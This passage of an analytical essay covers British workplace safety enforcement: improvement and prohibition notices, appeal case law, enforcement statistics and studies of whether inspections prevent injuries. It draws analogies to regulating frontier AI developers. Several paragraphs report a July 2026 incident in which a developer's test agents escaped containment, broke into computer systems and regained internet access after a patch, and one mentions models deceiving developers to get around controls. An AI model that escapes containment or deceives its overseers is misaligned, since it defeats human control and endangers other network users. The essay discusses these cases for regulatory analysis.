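The High Court's judgment in *MWH UK Ltd v Wise (HM Inspector of Health & Safety)* (2014) reproduces most of a real notice and describes how it came about. Northumbrian Water was refurbishing a tunnel under the River Tyne and had appointed MWH to coordinate safety planning. MWH's job included collecting information about hazards and advising Northumbrian Water on whether it was good enough. The asbestos surveys it collected were limited, and one recommended a fully intrusive survey before any major refurbishment. In May 2011, tests found asbestos fibres in pipes from the project, after workers in a subcontractor's workshop had started blasting the pipes clean.

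An HSE inspector, Victoria Wise, met MWH on 28 October 2011 and served an improvement notice dated 7 November. It cited the general duties in sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act and two of the construction regulations. Her reason was that MWH had gathered the surveys without being competent to advise its client on whether they were adequate. The schedule required MWH to train the staff who assess such surveys, using a trainer with practical experience, and listed the topics to cover. MWH could instead comply by equally effective means. The deadline was 6 January 2012, 60 days after the date of the notice.

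Wise also used the covering letter to advise MWH about asbestos awareness training for its engineers and surveyors who visited sites, so MWH received both an order about one failing and advice about another. The main contractor and two subcontractors also received improvement notices. The subcontractors had to introduce a system, which HSE could audit, for checking for asbestos before starting any work that might expose their employees to it.

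MWH appealed on 28 November, which suspended the notice. The tribunal heard five days of evidence the following September and gave its decision on 12 December 2012, eleven months after the original deadline. It agreed that MWH had broken the law, because the company should have told Northumbrian Water not to start construction without a full survey. But it disagreed with Wise about the cause. It found that MWH's staff were competent and that the company lacked a system to make sure they gave this advice. The tribunal upheld the notice on that basis and left the two sides to agree on a new schedule. MWH then went to the High Court and argued, among other things, that the changes were too unclear to work with. The High Court heard the case in February 2014, more than two years after Wise's deadline for the training.

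The tribunal agreed with the inspector that there was a breach but thought the remedy was wrong. Training would have cost MWH money without dealing with the cause. The appeal corrected that mistake, but it delayed any legally binding remedy for the breach.

### Whether inspectors make law

An improvement notice turns a general duty into an instruction to one company to fix one problem by a set date. Section 3 of the 1974 Act required MWH to protect the public so far as was reasonably practicable. In late 2011, one inspector took this to require a training course on a list of asbestos topics within about two months, by 6 January 2012. After the same discovery of asbestos, HSE told both subcontractors to introduce a system of checks but told MWH, which had a different job on the project, to train its staff.

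One can object that the inspector is making law case by case. Parliament did not decide that coordinators need this training, and no one consulted the industry. Another inspector might have asked for something else. HSE's drafting guidance adds to the concern. HSE advises that the existence of a risk should be enough to uphold the notice when the known facts call for improvement but it is hard to work out which reasonable steps the company failed to take. An inspector could then order a change without a clear idea of what the company should have done.

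A company can appeal to a tribunal, which pays regard to the inspector's expertise but reaches its own decision. The inspector's reading of the law is therefore final only if the company accepts it. Appeal is a good safeguard for a company like MWH, which could pay for five days of hearings, but a small garage will usually find it cheaper to buy the hoist, and then nobody will test whether the law required one.

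A stronger reply is that the company would be worse off if a court interpreted the duty after the event, because the court may punish it for guessing wrong. With an improvement notice, the company learns in advance what the duty requires, has at least three weeks to act or appeal, and commits the offence of disobeying the notice only if it then does nothing. For most companies that is surely fairer. The risk with a frontier AI developer is that it could easily afford to appeal and might have replaced the model before a tribunal ruled.

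## Prohibition notices: stopping work without a court order

A company that appeals against a prohibition notice must still stop the prohibited work while it waits for the outcome, and it commits a crime if it carries on. The conditions for issuing a notice are fairly easy to meet, considering how drastic the power is.

### The conditions in section 22

Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 22* (1974), an inspector may serve a prohibition notice on a person if, in the inspector's opinion, an activity under that person's control involves a risk of serious personal injury. The activity may be under way or likely to happen. The notice must state the inspector's opinion, identify the causes of the risk, and direct the person not to carry on the activity until they have remedied those causes.

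The ban therefore ends when the firm removes the danger. A firm that has replaced a defective scaffold can go back to work, and section 22 does not require the inspector's permission. But if the repair is inadequate, the firm has disobeyed the notice by restarting, so it has a good reason to ask the inspector first.

An inspector can issue a prohibition notice even if nobody has broken the law. HSE tells its inspectors that a reasonable belief that there is a risk of serious personal injury is enough. If the inspector also thinks there is a breach, the notice must name the provision and give reasons. A firm could therefore take every precaution that the general duty requires and still have to stop. However, safety law must apply to the activity in some way, so an inspector could not use section 22 against something that the 1974 Act and its regulations do not cover.

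Mr Justice Collins (2014) accepted in *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague (HM's Health & Safety Inspectors)* that even a remote risk can justify a notice, as long as it is more than fanciful or trivial. Section 22 also does not mention cost, whereas the general duty takes it into account. Suppose closing a room for a day costs a firm £50,000 and avoids a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death. That is £500 million per life saved, which on almost any view is grossly disproportionate, so the general duty would not require the closure. Section 22 would still allow the inspector to close the room, unless a tribunal thought the chance was too small to count as a risk. The only protection is that the inspector "may" serve a notice but does not have to.

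Section 22 requires a risk of serious personal injury, so damage to property or data does not count. The agents in the July 2026 incident broke into computer systems, and an inspector would have struggled to show that this put anyone in physical danger. Section 22 would probably not have covered the incident, even if it had applied to OpenAI. A stop order for AI would need a wider definition of harm.

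### Why the danger need not be imminent

An inspector can stop work immediately over a serious danger that is not imminent, though people often assume this power is limited to emergencies. Until 1987, a notice could take effect immediately only if the risk was imminent. A notice about a serious but less pressing danger had to take effect later. *Amendments of Part I of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a schedule to the Consumer Protection Act 1987, removed this condition. It also extended notices from future activities "about" to be carried on to those "likely" to be, so an inspector who learns of a dangerous plan no longer has to wait until the work is about to start.

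The wording of the Act seems clear that the risk need not be immediate. Parliament took the word "imminent" out of section 22 but left it in section 25, which deals with seizing dangerous objects, so a court would have little reason to read it back into section 22. Pump Court's *The first word in Enforcement Notices* (2016), a commentary by barristers, points out that no appeal court has confirmed this reading, though it doubts that the distinction between immediate and non-immediate risk matters much.

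The change matters most for harm that builds up slowly. A worker who breathes in silica dust today may not fall ill for many years, but each day's exposure adds to the damage. HSE's guidance treats this as a case for stopping the work at once.

### Immediate and deferred notices

A prohibition notice takes effect either immediately, if it says so, or at the end of a period the inspector sets. HSE wants inspectors to defer a notice only if stopping at once would be more dangerous than carrying on for a while. Its example is an industrial process that is dangerous to interrupt, so the operator needs time to shut it down safely. An AI model that hospitals relied on might be similar.

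The choice also affects what happens if the inspector has made a mistake. An inspector can withdraw a deferred notice at any time before it takes effect. The Act contains no power to withdraw an immediate notice, even if the firm's evidence convinces the inspector, so the firm can only get rid of it by appealing.

Inspectors can combine a prohibition notice with an improvement notice. If a firm is using an unguarded power press because its maintenance is poor, the inspector can ban use of the press immediately and give the firm a few weeks to set up a proper maintenance system.

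A prohibition notice stays in force during an appeal unless the firm persuades the tribunal to suspend it, because someone could be hurt while the case is pending. A firm that has had to stop work therefore wants a decision quickly. Any suspension runs only from the day the tribunal grants it, so it does not excuse anything the firm did before then.

### Seizing the dangerous object

An order to stop work is of little use against a danger that will continue regardless, such as a leaking gas cylinder. Section 25 of the 1974 Act lets an inspector seize an article or substance that is a cause of imminent danger and make it harmless, by destroying it if necessary. According to Rushmoor Borough Council's *Enforcing health and safety*, its inspectors can also use the power to disable equipment by removing fuses or to take the keys to a plant room.

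The conditions are stricter than for a notice. The inspector must find the object on premises they have a right to enter, and must have reasonable cause to believe that it is a cause of imminent danger of serious personal injury. If the object is one of a batch, the inspector must first take a sample if practicable and leave part of it with a responsible person at the premises. The inspector must then write and sign a report and give copies to that person and the owner. These steps preserve evidence for a later dispute. This matters because the appeal to a tribunal under section 24 covers only notices, and the object might no longer exist by the time anyone could hear an appeal.

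Section 25 would be much less useful against software. An inspector could seize a server, but the same model might be running on another, a problem that OpenAI itself had in July.

### Work that has already stopped

A firm will often stop work voluntarily after a serious accident and promise not to restart until it is safe. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash near Paddington station in London on 5 October 1999, the courts had to decide whether an inspector can still serve a prohibition notice in those circumstances. Trains had stopped running on the affected line, and Railtrack, the company responsible for the track and signals, had given formal undertakings about the use of a signal that inspectors considered unsafe. The Deputy Chief Inspector of Railways served a prohibition notice anyway.

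Railtrack's case depended on whether there were any "activities" to prohibit when no trains were running. Mr Justice Sullivan held in 2001 that there were, because activities can include suspended ones. He upheld the notice even though trains were unlikely to resume before the repairs. *Railtrack Plc v Smallwood*, a summary of the judgment, describes the notice as a "belt and braces" measure to reassure the public. The inspector could have served the notice before the crash, which only confirmed the need for it.

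Promising to control a danger therefore does not prevent a notice, but remedying it may. In *Chilcott v Thermal Transfer Ltd* (2009), the High Court cancelled a notice about work at height because the company already had a plan in operation that satisfied the inspector. The difference seems reasonable, since Railtrack had only promised to keep the danger under control, whereas Thermal Transfer had already dealt with it.

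The Railtrack ruling is very relevant to AI companies because they can pause a system and restart it within hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company had patched its software service and resumed testing. OpenAI had stopped voluntarily and had honestly tried to fix the problem. A notice would have made it a crime to restart before the repair worked, which would have given the company a strong reason to test the patch properly first.

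### Dangers that turn out not to exist

An inspector often has to decide before all the facts are available, and will sometimes stop work that was safe. In two cases, one about electricity and one about stairs, British judges disagreed over what a tribunal should do when this happens.

On 13 December 2012, three inspectors visited a building site in Leeds where Rotary Yorkshire was installing electrical equipment. In a high-voltage room they found exposed conductors that, if live, could kill anyone who touched them. The switch was locked in the off position. Only three employees had access to the keys, which were in a safe whose own key was in another safe with a coded lock. The inspectors believed the conductors were dead, but Rotary had no documents to prove it, and nobody on site that day had the authority to test them. Sarah Hague, one of the inspectors, served an immediate notice that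 banned anyone from entering the room except to make the system safe. The next day an authorised person tested the conductors and found that they were dead and had been during the visit.

The tribunal upheld the notice but changed the reasons stated in it. Hague had written that the conductors could be "energised and made live". The tribunal thought there was almost no chance of that, given the locks and safes, and substituted the words "are exposed and cannot be proved dead".

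Collins quashed the notice. The most senior inspector had testified that the inspectors would not have served it if Rotary had proved on the day that the conductors were dead. Collins reasoned that the inspectors could have waited one day for the test and, in the meantime, used their power under section 20 of the Act to order that nobody disturb the room. Disobeying that order would also have been a crime. He added that with a respectable business, advice may sometimes be enough, which is close to what the theory of responsive regulation recommends.

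The Court of Appeal restored the notice in June 2015. The law firm Burges Salmon (2015) reported that the court agreed with Hague on every point. The section 20 power exists to preserve a scene while inspectors investigate, and Hague had already concluded that there was a risk. An inspector who has reached that conclusion does not have to try a milder measure first. The court also held that a tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew or ought to have known at the time. *Hague (Inspector of Health and Safety) v Rotary Yorkshire Ltd* quotes Lord Justice Laws's concern that an appeal might otherwise seem to question a notice that the inspector had a duty to serve.

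The second case had started in April 2013, when inspectors visited a Chevron oil and gas installation in the North Sea. They thought that the stairs and walkways leading to the helicopter deck had corroded so badly that someone might fall through. One inspector tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. The inspectors served a prohibition notice, and Chevron appealed in May. In July it removed the metalwork and sent it for testing. The expert's report, dated March 2014, found that all of it met the British Standard for strength except the panel the inspector had tested, which would probably have passed too if he had not hit it with the axe.

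The tribunal said it would have upheld the notice, with changes, on the evidence the inspectors had at the time. But after taking the tests into account, it found there had been no risk and cancelled the notice. Scotland's highest civil court agreed in April 2016, less than a year after the English Court of Appeal had decided the opposite. For almost two years, courts in the two countries interpreted the same section of the Act differently.

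In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited*, Lady Black (2018) held for the Supreme Court that a tribunal hearing an appeal must decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and that it can use any relevant evidence, including evidence that nobody had until later. An inspector needs only an opinion to serve a notice, but the appeal is against the notice itself. If the stairs at issue were strong enough on the day of the visit, the tribunal must cancel the notice, even if the inspector was right to serve it.

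Lady Black's most persuasive argument was practical. An inspector cannot withdraw an immediate notice, so under the Court of Appeal's rule, a firm with complete proof that there was never any danger would have no way to get the notice cancelled. It might even have to do unnecessary repairs before it could restart work. HSE answered that the inspector would not enforce the notice in such a case. She rejected this because the notice would still damage the firm's reputation and leave it at risk of prosecution, however unlikely.

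HSE also feared that inspectors would become too cautious. Lady Black thought they might become bolder, because they would know that a tribunal could correct a mistake. The ruling does not make a notice less effective while it is in force. Both sides agreed that a firm which disobeys a notice commits an offence even if a tribunal later cancels the notice, so Chevron could not have used the stairs in April 2013 and relied on the test results as a defence.

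The ruling allows later evidence about conditions when the inspector served the notice, but it does not help a firm that fixed a real danger afterwards. Because later evidence can defeat a notice, the inspector's stated reasons are very important. Today, a tribunal might well cancel a notice like Hague's if its only ground was that the conductors could be live. Collins noted that the inspectors could instead have relied on Rotary's lack of any system for proving that conductors were dead, which the next day's test would not have disproved. Similarly, an official who halted a deployment because a model seemed able to help someone make a weapon could lose the appeal if better tests showed that it could not. The official would be in a stronger position relying on the developer's failure to check.

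### Who has to stop

A notice binds only the person who receives it, so the inspector has to find somebody who controls the activity. In the *Singh* case of 2021, HSE took about six months to do this. According to the *Judgment of the Employment Tribunal* from Employment Tribunals (Scotland), volunteers were building a Sikh temple in Irvine, Scotland, as an act of religious service. There was no construction company, and whoever turned up each day agreed among themselves what to do. After complaints from the public in September 2020, HSE served notices on the town's existing temple, but dropped them when minutes showed that the temple had stopped funding the project.

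Two inspectors returned on 16 March 2021. When they asked who was in charge, the volunteers fetched Mr Singh, who would not let them in. The inspectors called the police and entered through a gap in the fence. Volunteers were riding to the upper floors in a cage strapped to a forklift with missing and damaged mirrors, and in places there was only a rope or some timber to stop them falling. The inspectors wrote three prohibition notices in their cars, one each for the condition of the forklift, lifting people in the cage, and the unprotected edges. Mr Singh refused to take the notices, so the inspectors left them on the ground under a rock.

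Almost as soon as the forklift was banned, a neighbour told the police that two men were lying out of sight on the roof. Without the forklift there was no way to get them down, so the police called a fire engine.

Singh argued on appeal that safety law did not apply, because volunteers are not at "work". The 1974 Act defines work as something done by employees and the self-employed, so the tribunal deleted the general duties in sections 2 and 3 from the one notice that cited them. But the regulations on equipment and on work at height also apply to anyone else with some control over the work, and Singh had some control whenever he joined in the group's decisions. The tribunal affirmed all three prohibition notices, even though nobody had been hurt and HSE could have served the same notices on other volunteers. It reworded two of the notices to cover work at height only to the extent of his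 control.

In the same case, the tribunal cancelled four improvement notices, all of which HSE had stopped defending by the end of the hearing. The tribunal did not reject any notice that HSE still defended, so the mixed result is weaker evidence about the inspectors' judgement than it first seems.

Singh had sold the land a year before the inspectors came, although the land register still showed him as the owner. The sale made no difference, because ownership and control are separate questions. In *Eze & Anor v Health And Safety Executive*, Mr Justice Foskett (2014) allowed an owner's appeal for the same reason. Inspectors had served prohibition notices on Kinsley Eze and his wife, Sawako Hara, over dangerous building work at an office block in Harwich, which the couple had permission to convert into flats. Hara was the registered owner, but there was no evidence that she had visited the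 site during the work or given anyone an instruction. Foskett dismissed Eze's appeal, because the workers called him "the boss" and he had told the local council that work would not stop "under any circumstances".

Eze did what he had said he would, and in June 2014 a jury convicted him of five offences under the 1974 Act, three of them for ignoring prohibition notices. The judge sentenced him to a total of 30 months in prison. The threat of prison is probably what makes a notice effective against someone like him, who would treat a fine as another building cost.

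An inspector can also serve a notice on an employee in control of a dangerous process, even if the employee is only following instructions and does not know the process is unsafe. HSE tells inspectors to contact the employer as well and to consider serving a notice on both. At an AI company, the equivalent employee would be the engineer running a test.

### The cost of a mistake

A firm that has to stop work loses money, and it may lose customers too. The law requires some notices to stay on the public register for at least three years. Collins thought a notice would obviously put a firm at a disadvantage when bidding for a contract. HSE's barrister replied that firms often say this but rarely produce evidence. The lack of evidence did not surprise Collins, since customers seldom explain why they chose another firm.

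The Court of Appeal in *Rotary* held that this kind of harm is irrelevant to whether a notice was justified. That seems right if people are in danger, but the law must then protect the firm in some other way. HSE does so by leaving a notice off the register until the time for an appeal has passed, and never adds it if the appeal succeeds.

There is no similar protection against lost income. Section 24 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, "Appeal against improvement or prohibition notice", does not mention compensation, so a firm that wanted its losses back would have to bring a separate claim in the civil courts. Parliament seems to have expected that somebody might sue an inspector, because section 26 lets the authority that appointed the inspector cover the cost. But such a claim would be hard to win against an inspector who had acted sensibly on the information available,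 so in most cases the firm will have to bear the loss itself. In *Chevron*, Lady Black described the inspector as "fully justified" even though she upheld the cancellation of his notice.

This is arguably unfair, since the public gets the benefit of the precaution and an innocent firm pays for it. American constitutional law limits when officials can act before a hearing because of this concern. In Britain, the usual answer is that compensation would make inspectors hesitate, and that a firm can do a lot to avoid a mistaken notice. Lady Black expected the threat of disruption to encourage firms to keep proof that their work is safe ready for inspectors. This answer is convincing in Rotary's case, where a record of a recent test would have satisfied the inspectors on the spot, but less so in Chevron's, where the company had to take the stairs apart and send them to a laboratory to prove that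 they were safe.

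## What the record of notices shows

Making an innocent firm bear the cost of a mistaken notice is easier to justify if mistakes are rare and notices prevent injuries. HSE's annual totals provide a little evidence about how rare mistakes are. To find out whether notices prevent injuries, researchers have to compare workplaces that inspectors visited with similar ones that they did not.

### Notices and prosecutions

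HSE issued more than 4,800 notices and completed 265 prosecutions in 2025/26, according to Bridges' *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, a lawyer's summary of HSE's annual report. That is about 18 notices for every prosecution. HSE had given a figure of 250 prosecutions at its annual meeting in July 2026, according to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). That figure would make the ratio about 19 to one.

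For the year before, the *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) separates the two kinds of notice. Inspectors made over 13,200 inspections and served about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices, and HSE completed 246 prosecutions. These numbers do form a pyramid, with fewer actions at each step from inspection to prosecution.

The shape is only weak evidence that inspectors practise responsive regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory is about how a regulator treats one firm over time. Inspectors who matched each response to the seriousness of the breach would produce the same shape, because minor breaches are more common than grave ones. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists fatalities, repeated breaches and persistent poor compliance as the kinds of case HSE prosecutes. A firm that repeats its breaches has probably had a warning first,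 but HSE may prosecute a firm where someone dies without an earlier warning.

Notices have become much more common relative to prosecutions since the 1974 Act came into force:

| Year | Notices | HSE prosecutions | Notices per prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 7,599 | 1,588 | 5 |
| 1985 | 14,531 | 1,286 | 11 |
| 2019/20 | 7,075 | 325 | 22 |
| 2020/21 | 2,929 | 199 | 15 |
| 2023/24 | about 7,000 | 248 | 28 |
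| 2024/25 | about 4,400 | 246 | 18 |
| 2025/26 | over 4,800 | 265 | 18 |

The first two rows come from Hansard (1987) and overstate the ratio, because they include local authorities' notices but not their prosecutions. From 1975 to 1985, there were between 1,260 and 1,671 prosecutions a year, close to the 1972 figure of 1,527. The Robens committee had wanted notices to replace most prosecutions, but in the first decade inspectors seem to have used them alongside prosecutions.

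HSE started 696 prosecutions in 2015/16, according to the trade union CWU, and completed 265 in 2025/26, a drop of about 60%. Improvement notices fell by less, from 5,700 in 2015/16 to about 3,200 in 2024/25, or 44%.

Those prosecutions now cost firms far more. Personnel Today reported an average penalty of £18,765 in HSE cases in 2004/05. In 2024/25 courts imposed more than £33 million on the firms and people HSE prosecuted, or about £140,000 per conviction. Judges have followed tougher sentencing guidelines since February 2016. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended severe sanctions that a regulator rarely uses, and Britain has moved in that direction, though possibly more because of tight budgets than because the government was following the theory.

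### Why the totals fell

HSE inspections fell by 35%, from 20,200 in 2014/15 to 13,200 in 2024/25, according to *HSE is broke* (O'Neill, 2026), an article in a campaigning magazine on workers' safety. HSE's chief executive told MPs in 2025 that budget cuts since 2010 had forced it to find £100 million in savings. Its total spending rose from £245 million in 2020/21 to £310 million in 2024/25, but it was also setting up a new regulator for tall buildings and taking over the regulation of chemicals from the EU.

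Fewer inspections cannot fully explain the fall in notices, because between 2023/24 and 2024/25 inspections fell by 10% while notices fell by 37%. Prosecutions don't follow inspections closely either. British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* gives 16,800 proactive inspections for 2022/23, more than in 2025/26, but only 216 prosecutions. The very low figures for 2020/21 in DWF's *HSE Statistics and Falling Prosecutions* (2022) are easier to explain, because the pandemic restricted investigations and closed courts.

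Inspectors' experience may also matter. When prosecutions fell by 23% in 2018/19, the British Safety Council's *Prosecutions for safety breaches reach record low* suggested that the number of trainee inspectors could be the cause. If so, a new AI inspectorate might bring few cases in its early years, whatever its powers.

A fall in the number of notices can mean that the system is working or that it is short of staff. HSE issued 8,445 notices in 2004/05, a quarter below the average of the previous six years. HSE said this was because employers were dealing with problems before an inspector had to order them to, and because inspectors' work had become more complex and took longer.

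Changes in procedure can distort the totals too. Hansard (2004) gives 38,911 notices for 1997/98 and 10,900 for the following year. Until 1998 HSE also issued "notices of intent", which gave a firm two weeks to fix a problem and avoid an improvement notice. The end of that practice probably accounts for most of the drop.

New Zealand's safety law also provides for improvement and prohibition notices. WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026) reports 4,595 improvement notices and 1,081 prohibition notices from 12,880 workplace assessments in 2025/26. That is 44 notices for every 100 visits, against 32 in Britain. New Zealand has less than a tenth of Britain's population, yet its regulator issued more notices than HSE did. British local authorities also serve notices, as HSE's *Enforcement in Great Britain* (2016) explains,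 so the real gap is smaller. Still, New Zealand's workplaces seem unlikely to be so much more dangerous than Britain's. The number of notices probably depends at least as much on how many inspectors a country employs and how readily they issue notices.

Injury statistics don't show whether issuing fewer notices did any harm. In 2024/25, as notices fell by more than a third, the number of workers killed fell from 138 to 124, while the number of injuries that workers reported in surveys rose from 604,000 to 680,000. The two measures moved in opposite directions, and neither shows that the fall in notices caused the change.

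### Successful appeals

Firms very rarely get an improvement notice cancelled on appeal. Mondaq's *Health and safety by numbers*, an article from about 2016, used data HSE supplied on request to put the chance of a successful appeal at 1 in 7,682. That must be a share of all notices served, because firms bring far fewer than 7,682 appeals. A firm that does appeal therefore has much better odds.

Inspectors may be wrong more often than once in 7,682 notices, because many firms comply when that is cheaper than arguing, and HSE sometimes withdraws a notice or stops defending it before a tribunal has to decide. The figure also leaves out appeals against prohibition notices. The low number of successful appeals still suggests that improvement notices place little burden on tribunals. Appeals would probably be much more common among frontier AI developers, since there are only a few of them and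 all can afford lawyers.

### Whether inspections prevent injuries

Regulators often cite surveys of the firms they visit. HSE reports that 77% of duty holders took action as a result of a visit. In New Zealand, 95% of surveyed workplaces that identified improvements after an assessment had made them or were making them. Managers have an obvious reason to tell a regulator that they acted, and the changes they made may not have prevented injuries.

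An experiment in California provides more convincing evidence. The state's safety agency chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random, so they should not have differed systematically from those it passed over. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

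This is good evidence that inspections work, but an inspector in California looks around, talks to managers, and may also issue a citation, impose a fine and order the firm to correct a hazard. The experiment randomised visits rather than orders, so it measures the combined effect of all these actions.

Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of penalties from that of inspections alone. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa et al., 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland et al., 2012) followed factories in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005 and found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19%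 to 24% a year over the following two years. Inspections without penalties had no such effect, and neither did inspections of any kind at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

These results don't show that improvement notices, which carry no fine, are ineffective. American inspectors mostly impose penalties where they find serious breaches, so the inspections without penalties include many where there was little to fix. An American citation also sets a date for correcting the hazard, whether or not it comes with a fine. The factories that paid a penalty had therefore usually received something like an improvement notice as well, and the comparison cannot show which of the two made them safer. British notices are also backed by the threat of prosecution, unlike inspections that end in advice.

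There is very little good research on the effect of the order alone. Researchers could measure it by comparing inspectors who readily serve notices with inspectors who prefer to give advice, provided that inspectors are assigned to firms at random. HSE's records might make such a study possible.

Because Britain publishes its notices, they may also influence firms that do not receive one. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied press releases that the US workplace safety agency issued when a penalty exceeded a certain amount. He compared the neighbours of firms with penalties just above the cut-off to the neighbours of firms with penalties just below it. A press release led nearby workplaces in the same industry to comply better, and Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement. An entry in HSE's register attracts much less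 attention than a press release, so its effect is probably smaller, although a notice to a leading AI company would be international news.

### A test of responsive regulation

None of these studies tested whether it helps to escalate and relent as Ayres and Braithwaite advise. Nielsen and Parker tried to test this in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition and consumer regulator. They measured how far firms thought the regulator had adjusted its treatment to their conduct, and compared this with the attitudes and compliance the firms reported.

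Nielsen and Parker found only weak support for the theory. There was little sign that the regulator practised tit for tat as the theory describes, and the links between responsive treatment and firms' later behaviour were small. The survey relied on firms' own accounts of how the regulator had treated them and how well they had complied, and a manager who resents the regulator may answer both questions differently from one who does not. The study is better evidence that tit for tat is hard to carry out than that it fails when carried out. A regulator with thousands of firms to watch can seldom remember what each one did last time, but an inspectorate with five or six companies could.

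### Sites where accidents are rare

Levine, Toffel and Johnson could detect a 9.4% change because injuries are common in high-hazard industries and hundreds of workplaces took part. Nobody could run the same test on catastrophes at a few AI companies. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of a decade without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If notices halved each company's risk, the chance would rise to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. A decade without a catastrophe is more likely than not in both cases, so the public would learn very little from one about whether the notices had worked.

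Measures that reduce ordinary injuries do not necessarily reduce the risk of disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistakenly treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Guards and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but they do not stop a tower from being overfilled with fuel. Similarly, an AI developer could correct every minor fault an inspector pointed out and still have no reliable way to contain its most capable model.

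Industries with rare but severe accidents are therefore a closer comparison than ordinary factories, and their regulators rely less on notices. The Office for Nuclear Regulation usually serves only a handful a year on Britain's licensed nuclear sites. Railway inspectors also mostly give advice. HSE inspects chemical plants and offshore installations under a separate programme, but does not list the resulting notices separately in its headline totals. Inspectors do sometimes stop work offshore, as in the case of Chevron's helicopter deck.

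These regulators can issue few notices without being lenient. They visit the same few sites repeatedly, and they have less need to order operators to stop because they can withhold permission for important steps. A nuclear operator must have the regulator's consent to restart a reactor after a periodic shutdown, and an offshore installation cannot operate until HSE has accepted its safety case, a document in which the operator explains why the installation is safe.

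Approval in advance takes a lot of expert time. HSE had 186 assessments of safety reports from major-hazard sites due in the year to March 2026 and finished 158 (85%) on schedule, above its target of 75% (HSE, 2026). A target that lets a quarter of assessments run late would suit few AI companies, which now release new models within weeks of each other.

Inspectors can also serve notices on firms that check for harm badly. In July 2026, HSE served its first prohibition notice on an occupational health provider, a company that other employers pay to monitor their workers for signs of disease. Its health surveillance staff were inadequately trained, unqualified and unsupervised, and HSE thought this put workers at risk of serious and irreversible harm. Workers whose illness the provider missed might have stayed in jobs that were making them worse, even though the provider itself had not exposed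 anyone to dust or chemicals. An outside firm that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has a similar role.

The law goes further for large chemical sites. The *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require the authorities to prohibit a site from operating if its precautions against a major accident are seriously deficient, and allow them to do so if the operator has not submitted its safety report on time. When the report is late, officials do not have to prove that the plant is dangerous, and the operator could not use later tests to get the ban cancelled the way Chevron did.

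## What a civil suit can and cannot do

American laws on frontier AI also require developers to file safety documents. But if a developer does not file one, no official can shut anything down. The state's attorney general has to sue, and the main penalty is a fine.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act does not provide for an order to correct or halt a model, and the Office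 of Emergency Services cannot tell a developer what to do about the incidents it reports.

SB 53 resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that the government doesn't have to approve the rules a company writes for itself. A company that publishes an undemanding framework and follows it has little to fear. The reporting duty is also narrow, because loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the July 2026 attack, unless the attack fell under a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

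New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The attorney general will be able to sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to collect developers' filings, make rules and publish reports, but gives it no power to order a developer to correct or withdraw a model. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had penalties of up to $30 million and banned deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban before signing. The attorney general can still use an older statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, to ask a judge to stop a business from breaking the law repeatedly.

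Illinois has a frontier law too, and it appears to follow the same pattern of reporting duties that the attorney general enforces in court.

These fines are far larger than the £4,000 per notice that the Lincolnshire metal company paid, but the companies facing them are also far larger. A developer that earns $10 million a day from a model would make back a $1 million penalty in under two and a half hours.

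### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws older and broader than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The title page does not cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of almost any other statute.

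Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. He alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it removed safeguards from the models it was testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance claim rests on the danger to everyone else who uses a networked computer. In the California Attorney General's Office's statement announcing the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The claim is an ambitious use of nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares and began with problems like blocked roads and foul smells.

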